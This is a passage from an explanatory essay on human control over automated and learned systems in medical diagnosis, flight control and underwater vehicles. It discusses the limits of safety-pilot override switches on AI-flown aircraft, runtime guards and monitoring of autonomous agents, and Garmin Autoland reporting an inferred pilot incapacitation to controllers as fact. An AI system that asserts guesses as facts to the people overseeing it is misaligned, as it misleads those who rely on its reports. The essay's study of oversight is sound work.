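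Results can look even better when a disease is rare. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, include an Indian study in which software cleared 99.8% of more than a million X-rays. Only one in a thousand of the cleared X-rays was abnormal, but the software missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That conclusion is too confident, because only two of their eleven studies followed patients as they arrived, and they rate five at high risk of bias.

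Hospitals have been slower to stop having doctors check the results than regulators have been to approve the software. Leiden University Medical Centre has ChestLink but does not let it report alone because, according to Oxipit, the law still requires a physician to validate the result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a human must sign every report in the UK. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups so that healthy people can go home quickly (AuntMinnieEurope, *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*).

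### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, rules out skin cancer in patients whom doctors have referred urgently. A health worker photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a phone, and a learned model classifies the lesion. Where hospitals use DERM autonomously, a patient whose lesion it classes as harmless can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the photos.

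In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway, but found little evidence on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

An early study by Phillips and colleagues, *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma in Images of Skin Lesions* (2019), shows how such a gap arises. Of its 514 patients, 484 were white. When the researchers set the threshold low enough to catch every melanoma in their images, the software cleared 64.8% of the other lesions. They chose that threshold already knowing which lesions were melanomas, so the software could still miss melanomas in new patients. Its accuracy also varied with the camera, with an AUC of 0.958 for one model of iPhone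 and 0.918 for a digital SLR.

### Language models on test cases and with patients

Unlike IDx-DR, which checks one kind of image for one disease, a language model can respond to any complaint a patient describes, so its maker cannot test it on a defined set of inputs. Language models have done very well on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the participant asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Their system was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.

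The doctors could not use search engines or consult colleagues, which they would do at work. More importantly, every case involved a serious disease. A system that suspected rare diseases in everyone might do well on this test but send many healthy people for scans and biopsies.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues tested Google's AMIE in a setting closer to a consultation. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and chatted by text with either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors rarely diagnose by text chat, and the actors had scripts that included the relevant symptoms.

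People who describe symptoms in their own words may leave out the one that matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual methods. Newer models are much more capable and may ask better questions, but higher scores on written cases would not prove that they do.

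The largest early test with real patients kept a clinician in charge. Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes and warned of possible errors. Doctors who later examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, but their patients were not significantly more likely to feel better. The study supports using a model to check a clinician's work, but it did not test whether a model can diagnose alone. Regulators have only begun to test systems that act without a clinician, as in Utah's pilot of Doctronic, which renews some prescriptions.

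### New versions, new cameras and different patients

A frozen diagnostic model still needs updates, and each update can change who gets a doctor's attention. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the mammography software used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist reads any mammogram with the top score. The newer version looks better on this measure, but MASAI tested the older one.

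New equipment can require a new trial. The maker of IDx-DR developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, whose single picture of each eye has less contrast and shows less of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company tested this version in a new study at eight clinics, with FDA advice on the design.

Repeating the whole approval process for every change would discourage makers from correcting faults. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to support a new retinal camera, and commit to testing the update on a set number of patients and keeping sensitivity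 above 85%. The maker can release the update without another application only if it meets these conditions.

A plan helps because the maker must choose the test before knowing the result. But it covers only foreseen changes, and the FDA does not review each test result before patients get the new version. A plan also does not make a frozen model learn continuously.

Even if the software stays the same, a positive result is less likely to be right when fewer of the patients tested have the disease. If a clinic used IDx-DR on a group in which only 2% had the disease, 1,000 tests would produce about 17 true positives and 91 false ones, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. A positive result would be right about one time in six, instead of half the time. Sensitivity can change as well. Nash and colleagues point out that new scanners, different patients or new diagnostic criteria can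 make a model worse over time.

Hospitals normally find such problems by comparing reports with a later reading, which is impossible if nobody reads the images. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. The sample would have to be large, because at the miss rate that Storey and colleagues found, 4,000 X-rays would contain only about ten significant misses, or 20 if the rate doubled. To detect that difference reliably, radiologists at the five hospital sites would have to read about a third of the X-rays that the software reported as normal that year, which would undo a third of the reduction in their workload.

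### The four control questions in the clinic

| Role | Who sets goals and limits? | Who chooses each action? | Can a person stop a bad result in time? | Can anyone foresee behaviour in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The maker chooses which findings trigger an alert | The doctor | Yes, if she is willing to overrule a wrong alert | Partly, but the doctor also reads the case herself |
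| Triage | The maker and the hospital | Software orders the queue or assigns readers, and doctors diagnose | Usually, if low-priority patients do not wait too long | Partly, and doctors' readings reveal many errors |
| Ruling out normal cases | The maker and the hospital set the threshold, within the law | Software for cleared cases, a doctor for the rest | A false alarm, yes. A missed disease, only if someone asks for another look | Error rates are fairly predictable where researchers have tested it, much less so elsewhere |
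| Unchecked diagnosis | The maker sets the threshold, and the regulator approves the conditions of use | Software issues the result, and a specialist decides on treatment | A false alarm, yes. A missed disease, often not before the next test | Error rates are fairly predictable for approved patients and equipment |

Experiments on deference and loss of skill give reasons to doubt that doctors will use their power to overrule the software. Even so, the doctor who requested a test may know something that the software does not. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. They propose letting the requesting doctor ask a radiologist to read any X-ray that the software has cleared. This would help the smoker only if the doctor remembers that a patient with a normal X-ray may still be ill.

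## Flight control: software that limits, replaces or takes over from the pilot

A pilot cannot always ignore flight control software the way a doctor can ignore diagnostic software. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 holds the stick all the way back, the flight computers stop raising the nose when the wing comes close to a stall, the point at which it loses lift.

Engineers wrote the rules for those computers by hand, as they did for nearly all the software that controls airliners. Learned flight controllers have so far been used with people aboard only on test flights. Handwritten software has still caused some of the worst losses of human control in aviation, but it has also saved pilots who could no longer avoid a crash themselves.

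### Fly-by-wire and envelope protection

In older aircraft, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail, so each stick position produces a certain surface position. In fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick movement is a request to computers, which calculate how to move the surfaces to meet it.

In normal flight, an A320 pilot pulls the stick back to request a load factor, the force that presses people into their seats, measured in multiples of gravity (g). The pilot pushes the stick sideways to request a rate of roll. The computers measure the aircraft's motion many times a second and adjust the control surfaces until the motion matches the request. If a gust lifts the nose, the computers correct for it without input from the pilot.

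The computers also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that it can safely withstand. With its flaps retracted, the A320 limits the load factor to 2.5 g and the bank angle to 67 degrees. These limits are connected because, in a level turn with bank angle φ, the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight divided by cos φ. When lift is 2.5 times the weight, cos φ = 0.4 and φ is about 66 degrees. A pilot who banked much more steeply could not stay level without exceeding the load limit.

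Airbus pilots cannot exceed the limits, but they can use everything inside them without hesitation. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get the steepest climb the wing allows, without judging how close they are to a stall. On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, the controls become much heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past them. Airbus's design helps a startled pilot who would pull too hard, while Boeing's lets a pilot exceed the limits for a good reason that the engineers did not foresee. Both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records, so accident statistics do not show which design is better.

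Both designs depend on their sensors. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean sent the flight computers short bursts of false data about the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The computers responded to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down twice. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than a hundred people were hurt, many by hitting the ceiling. The designers had written a filter for false readings but had not foreseen bursts 1.2 seconds apart.

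In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers could no longer calculate the stall protection reliably, so they dropped it and disconnected the autopilot, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The pilots, who were used to flying with the protection, pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and never recovered. All 228 people on board died.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

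Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX move the main tail surfaces through cables and hydraulics, so it is not a full fly-by-wire aircraft. Its larger engines sit further forward than those of earlier 737s. At high angles of attack they help push the nose up, which makes the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Certification rules require it to feel heavier, so Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

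MCAS could act when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was too high. It then turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large part of the tail that looks fixed, to bring the nose down. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, up to a total of 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch that turned the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

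In October 2018 mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor. They reached Jakarta safely, but their entry in the maintenance log did not mention that they had cut the power.

Another crew took off in the same aircraft on the morning of 29 October. The captain's column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up with the thumb switch, and MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who pressed the switch more briefly. The stabiliser moved a little further nose-down each time, until neither pilot could hold the aircraft level. It crashed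 into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines that MCAS existed and that pilots should cut the power to the stabiliser motor if it malfunctioned. Soon after take-off, the left sensor read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots cut the power. They could then move the stabiliser back only by turning a wheel by hand. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and at such a high speed the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the power back on and used the thumb switch only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

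Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it had given the nose-down commands, but objected that the final report covered too little of how the crew had managed thrust and trim. Both positions can be right. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds, but congressional investigators later found that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. A design does not leave the crew enough control if it is safe only when every crew reacts faster than that test pilot did.

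Boeing's corrections were simple. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the column. Engineers could write these rules quickly because they could read the program and see what it would do with a false reading. They could have seen this before the first crash. Engineers may be able to foresee a fault in handwritten software, but only if someone looks for it.

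### Learning in flight on NASA's F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested whether a learning controller could help a pilot keep flying a damaged aircraft. Its engineers used a modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings near the nose. They simulated damage with software that either locked one half of the horizontal tail in place or made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards moved.

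The computer calculated how a healthy F-15 would respond to the pilot's request and compared that with the aircraft's actual motion. Neural networks then added a correction to the ordinary control commands. They continued to learn in flight, adjusting their own weights to reduce the difference.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the benefit and the danger. The pilot requests a pitch rate of 10 degrees a second, but damage has cut the aircraft's response to 60% of normal, so it achieves only 6. The controller multiplies its command by 1 + w, where w starts at zero. After each step it adds 0.1 times the remaining error to w. The error is 4, so w becomes 0.4 and the response rises to 0.6 × 1.4 × 10 = 8.4. The next two steps give 9.4 and 9.7, so the aircraft soon responds almost as it did before the damage.

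If the controller learns four times as fast, adding 0.4 times the error, w jumps to 1.6 and the response to 15.6. This overshoots, so the controller corrects in the other direction. The response falls to 2.2, then rises to 21, and the error grows each time. The right speed of learning depends on how the damaged aircraft responds, which the engineers don't know beforehand.

NASA's pilots tested the networks in real flight by flying in formation with the tail half locked, both with and without the networks. Learning generally improved the pitch response but tended to produce pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. The pilot was adapting to the aircraft while the networks were adapting to the pilot's requests. NASA kept these flights within narrow limits, and the aircraft could return to its ordinary control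 laws if the pilot or a monitor disengaged the networks.

### Trained agents in the X-62A

The F-15's networks helped a human pilot, whereas machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A themselves. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force converted into a test aircraft. In September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for practice dogfights in which an agent flew it against a human pilot in another F-16.

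Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The machine-learning agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose to nose against another aircraft, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently but never needed to during the dogfights.

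A cockpit switch gives less protection against sudden errors than it seems to. If the aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. No safety pilot could have noticed and corrected a sudden wrong turn at that distance. The pilots relied on the team's earlier work, including the safety algorithms that, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the engineers wrote for the agent. The switch was more useful for slower problems, such as an agent drifting towards the edge of the test area.

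The flights showed that a trained agent can fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without breaking the pilots' safety norms. They don't establish how reliable the agent is, because there were few of them and the team sometimes changed the software within a day. Officials would not disclose who won the dogfights. Kohler calls the flights the first use of "machine-learning-based autonomy" in flight-critical systems. That is true only if the F-15's networks are excluded on the grounds that a pilot was still flying.

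In May 2024 the U.S. Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, sat in the front seat of the X-62A while software agents flew parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* dates the flight to 2 May. FlightGlobal reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, and that the X-62A never flies without a safety pilot.

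In the newest tests, from April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel series, the Air Force installed another company's agent and tested rules that keep an agent within limits set by the user (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). These rules are a runtime guard and can work faster than a safety pilot.

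The Air Force has also begun to fit ordinary F-16s for such tests. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with one switch. The engineers added the agent without altering the aircraft's core software, so the F-16 handles the way the pilot is used to when she takes back control.

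### Combat aircraft with nobody on board

Uncrewed aircraft have no cockpit switch. The US Air Force is testing several uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will accompany piloted fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flying in October 2025, and *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) describes the flight as semiautonomous. A year later, an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). A fighter pilot can give such a jet a task, but she can't correct each movement of its controls while flying her own aircraft.

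Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A completed its first fully autonomous flight in autumn 2026. Stassis (2026) adds in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that the Air Force plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Autonomous software is not necessarily learned, and the companies have disclosed little about which parts of their software they trained.

One of these jets, a YFQ-42A, crashed and was destroyed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the accident to the autopilot, which miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Neither account attributes the error to machine learning, and a handwritten program can easily make a similar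 one. The company changed the software and resumed flights in May.

### Auto GCAS: taking over when the pilot has no time

An F-16 student pilot in a hard turn at more than 8 g lost consciousness because the blood had drained from his brain. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, in another aircraft, knew what was wrong but could only shout "Two recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the student's aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

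Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The system, whose rules engineers wrote by hand, predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. A test pilot told Aviation Today (2018) that it waits until a conscious pilot would already have acted, a margin of about 1.5 seconds.

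The system had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Suppose a pilot makes 1,000 normal low passes for every real emergency. If the system pulled up needlessly on 1% of them, it would interrupt her ten times for each emergency, and she would soon turn it off. At 0.01%, it would interrupt her once for every ten emergencies, and she would probably leave it on. Engineers can reduce needless pull-ups by making the system wait longer before it acts, as long as the aircraft still has room to pull up.

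In tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this suggests it fails in fewer than about one in 550 activations, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that it has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since 2014. The company developed the system with government laboratories and has an interest in a high count, but a cockpit recording can show fairly clearly whether an unconscious pilot was about to hit the ground. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into terrain had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

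Civilian aircraft still mostly rely on warnings. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus had no plans for an automatic ground collision avoidance system. For light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) argue in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* that existing rules already offer a route to certification, provided that the system is independent of the autopilot it uses. An experimental version caused few needless activations in 53 flights totalling 61 hours. This is some evidence about false alarms, but the test was too short to show whether the system saves lives, because American light aircraft have only about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours.

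### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland, another handwritten system, takes over for much longer. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts the plan by radio and lands. Garmin designed it mainly for passengers whose only pilot has collapsed. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real emergency use.

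On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine, Autoland started automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low, and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It sent controllers a message reporting "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

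Both pilots were in fact conscious. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they decided to leave the system on. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first repeated the system's message that a pilot was incapacitated, then added in an update that the crew had made a conscious decision. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reports, citing the FAA, that the pilots had lost radio contact with controllers. People on the ground therefore had only the automated message to go by.

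The message did no harm here, because controllers clear the way for an aircraft in an emergency whether or not its pilots are incapacitated. But Autoland broadcast as fact that the crew could not fly, when it had only inferred this. If the pilots had taken over and chosen another runway, controllers at a busy airport could have expected the aircraft on the wrong one.

One successful landing is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Confidence in Autoland has to come from Garmin's test landings and the evidence it gave regulators for certification in 2020.

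### When an override gives the pilot more control

MCAS and Auto GCAS both move an aircraft's nose without being asked to by the pilot, but only Auto GCAS reliably does what the pilot would want. When the student was unconscious, the system did what he would have done if awake, and he had accepted its help by flying an aircraft he knew was fitted with it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it tracked his reasons. He had no control over the next four seconds with or without the system, but it gave him more control over whether he survived the flight.

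An override is likely to have this effect if it acts only when the pilot no longer can, has more accurate information than the pilot, and returns control afterwards. MCAS met none of these conditions. It activated while the crews were flying normally, relied on a single sensor that gave wrong readings, and kept reactivating.

It is harder to decide whether the pilot should be able to cancel an override. Pilots tend to insist on having the final say. The early Auto GCAS test team agreed and let them override the system at any time, but changed its mind after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. A disoriented pilot may be certain that the aircraft is level while it is diving, and will then fight the automatic recovery. But a pilot can also be right when the computers are wrong, as the Qantas captain was.

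The version in service has an override, according to Lockheed Martin. That seems a sensible compromise, because an unconscious pilot cannot use an override and a disoriented one has very little time to do so. Autoland involves no such conflict. The King Air's crew had 19 minutes to change their minds, so leaving the system on was a real decision. Leaving it on also freed them to deal with the loss of pressure.

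### What regulators allow

The US military can approve its own test aircraft, but a learned controller in a civil airliner would have to meet civil certification rules. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

The usual rules for aviation software are poorly suited to neural networks. Makers of the most critical software must trace each part of a program to a requirement and run tests that exercise every instruction and condition in the code. These tests are useful for a program like MCAS, in which an untested condition may hide a fault. But the code that runs a neural network consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions, repeated, so a few tests can exercise all of it even if the network would produce dangerous outputs for thousands of other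 inputs.

In Europe, EASA sorts AI into four levels according to what it does for the person using it:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without any link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically, under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

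An agent in the X-62A would be at Level 2, because a safety pilot watches it. Auto GCAS is harder to place, even setting aside that it is not learned. The pilot on board can cancel it, which suggests Level 2, but it acts only when she cannot oversee anything, which suggests Level 3. The levels specify who is supposed to supervise, but not whether that person has time to do so. Elsewhere in its framework, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic.

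EASA's rule proposal of November 2025 covers only assistance and human-AI teaming, and excludes systems that learn in service (AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Its general requirements follow the EU's AI Act, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). For Level 3 and for reinforcement learning, EASA (2026) has so far published only draft guidance, which was opened for comment in June. A company that wanted to put an agent like the X-62A's into an airliner would therefore still have no finished European rules to follow.

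The FAA's 2024 roadmap also sets principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. A maker can seek approval for each frozen version of a model, but the FAA still treats models that keep learning in use as a research topic.

NASA's F-15 helps explain this caution. Its networks learned within seconds, so nobody could have tested each new set of weights before the aircraft flew with it. If each of an airline's hundred aircraft learned from its own flights, their networks would soon differ. A pilot who switched aircraft might find that the second responded differently, and after a crash investigators could not repeat the network's decisions unless the aircraft had recorded its weights. Adapting to damage is useful, but a frozen network could provide some of that benefit if engineers trained it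 on many kinds of simulated damage and gave it the aircraft's recent responses as an input. It might still fail with damage unlike anything in its training.

A maker could also let a learned controller fly the aircraft with a simpler system as a safeguard. Auto GCAS would be a natural choice, because it calculates when to pull up in the same way whether a person or a network is flying. It would prevent only collisions with the ground, so the maker would need other safeguards against stalls, excessive loads and collisions with other aircraft.

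Certifying all this would not settle which decisions the machine may make. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an air taxi over a city with a thunderstorm on its route, poor communications and another aircraft entering its corridor. The onboard software, a remote operator and air traffic control might each choose a different way out. Yi proposes sorting decisions in advance into those a machine may make alone, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that a machine may make immediately and people review later. Aviation already has a similar rule, which gives collision-avoidance advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Without such a rule, the air taxi's software and the controller could send it in opposite directions, as happened at Überlingen.

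### The four control questions in flight

Manufacturers set most of the limits, and regulators approve them. The pilot chooses where and how to fly within those limits. In military tests, the test team also sets the minimum distance between the software agent's aircraft and any other aircraft. That distance protects the safety pilot more than her switch for taking back control does.

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot requests each manoeuvre and the computers determine how the control surfaces move. Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground, takes over flying for a few seconds, while Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. In the X-62A test aircraft, a software agent selects the manoeuvres as well. The remote pilot of an uncrewed jet may choose only the task.

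Whether a pilot can correct a bad software command depends mostly on height and time. The Qantas crew had more than 30,000 feet in which to recover, while both 737 MAX crews were near the ground and had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded and the control column shook. A switch that disconnects a system helps only if the pilot knows to use it and can fly the aircraft afterwards. The second 737 MAX crew used the right switch but then could not turn the manual trim wheel.

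Engineers can predict the behaviour of handwritten flight software well when its sensors work, and fairly well when a sensor fails in a way they have considered. They can test a frozen network, which no longer learns, in many simulated flights, but they have no accepted method for showing that it will almost never fail in flights they have not simulated. If the network keeps learning, they also have to predict what it will learn, which on the F-15 depended partly on how the pilot reacted to the network.

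## Submarines and underwater vehicles: acting without contact

An order from a ship or from land may reach an uncrewed vehicle a hundred metres under the sea too late or not at all, so people have to exercise most of their control before it dives. In the X-62A, by contrast, the safety pilot can disconnect the software agent at any time.

### Why water breaks contact

Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. A satellite phone's signal fades within centimetres of the surface. A 10-kilohertz signal reaches deeper, but loses almost two-thirds of its strength every 2.5 metres. Navies use such low frequencies to send short messages to submarines. The transmitting antennas are far too big for an underwater vehicle to carry, so it cannot reply in the same way.

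Sound travels much further, but only at about 1,500 metres a second. Suppose a vehicle 15 km from its ship reports an obstacle 80 metres ahead. Even if the crew reply instantly, the report and the answer each take ten seconds to arrive. At 5 metres a second, the vehicle covers 100 metres in those 20 seconds, so it hits the obstacle before it receives the answer. A signal to a Mars rover takes far longer, about 20 minutes according to Matthias, but a vehicle in deep water may get no signal at all.

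Sound also carries little data. An acoustic link over several kilometres might carry 1,000 bits a second, so a one-megabyte sonar image would take more than two hours to send. A navy also has reason to keep its vehicles quiet, because anyone listening can use the sound to find them. A cable solves these problems but limits how far the vehicle can go.

Distance through the air adds much less delay than distance through water. In July 2025 a control centre in Australia operated Excalibur, an uncrewed British submarine, while it was submerged in UK waters more than 10,000 miles away, according to the Royal Navy (2025). Radio covers that distance in well under a second, while a signal can take longer to cross a few kilometres of water. The navy did not explain how the signal crossed the water or which decisions Excalibur made itself.

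### Crewed submarines

A crewed submarine is often out of contact too, but the people who make the decisions are on board. Conventional control engineering is enough for an autopilot that holds the depth and heading the officer on watch has ordered. The autopilot compares them with the measured values and adjusts the rudder and the hydroplanes, the fins that tilt the boat up or down.

The crew on watch can take over by hand, and they often have time to do so. At 20 knots, with its nose 20 degrees down, a submarine descends about 3.5 metres every second. If the autopilot fails 200 metres above the depth limit, the crew have just under a minute to correct the dive.

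There is very little public evidence of learned control aboard crewed submarines, but navies keep such details secret, so some boats may have it. Navies' announcements tend to concern other uses of software. The Royal Navy (2025) has launched and recovered uncrewed vehicles from a submarine in the Mediterranean, and Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role* describes plans to use AI in designing a quieter attack submarine.

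### Learning to cross a minefield

In 1991 Alan Schultz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, published a method that used a genetic algorithm to teach an underwater vehicle to avoid collisions. Matthias lists it among learning systems "in use", but a companion paper from 1992, Schultz and Grefenstette's *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports only simulations.

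The simulated vehicle had to cross a minefield to reach a target. Its sonar covered 70 degrees ahead and sometimes missed a mine or showed one that wasn't there. A program called SAMUEL kept a collection of plans, each a set of rules such as "if the target is roughly ahead and nothing is close, go straight". It tried every plan in 20 random minefields, copied the better plans, exchanged rules between them and altered some rules.

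Random steering never reached the target, so the researchers wrote a few starting rules by hand. With those rules, the vehicle succeeded in 8% of attempts, rising to 96% after 100 generations. The researchers then switched off learning and tested the best plan in other minefields. It succeeded in 91% of attempts when the mines drifted, but in only 46% when there were 50 mines instead of 25. An operator who sent out a real vehicle expecting 25 mines could not call it back if there turned out to be 50.

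SAMUEL's scoring gave 1 point to a vehicle that reached the target and 50 / (50 + *d*) to one that failed at a distance *d* from it. A vehicle that hit a mine 150 units from the target therefore earned 0.25, while one that stopped safely 950 units away until its time ran out earned 0.05. The simulation counted both as lost, but a navy could recover the vehicle that had stopped. Anyone who used this scoring to train vehicles for real missions would be rewarding them more for being destroyed near the target than for surviving far from it.

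SAMUEL's plans consist of readable rules, so engineers could inspect the best one before using it. The researchers also planned to keep the learning in the simulator. They would use the best plan so far while SAMUEL searched for a better one, which amounts to releasing updates of a frozen model.

### Staying on the path or avoiding obstacles

Later researchers mostly trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. *Depth Control of Model-Free AUVs via Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simulated vehicle that learned to control its depth about as well as conventional controllers that rely on a model of the vehicle. The researchers also tested it on seafloor data from the South China Sea, still in simulation.

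Havenstrm, Rasheed and San (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for 3D Path-following and Collision Avoidance*, gave a simulated vehicle two goals that can conflict. Leaving aside some smaller penalties, the reward was

λ × (reward for staying on the path) + (1 − λ) × (reward for keeping away from obstacles).

They trained three controllers with different values of λ and ran each 400 times, at four levels of difficulty. Their results add up as follows:

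| Weight on the path (λ) | Reached the target | Collided | Missed the target without colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 248 | 116 | 36 |
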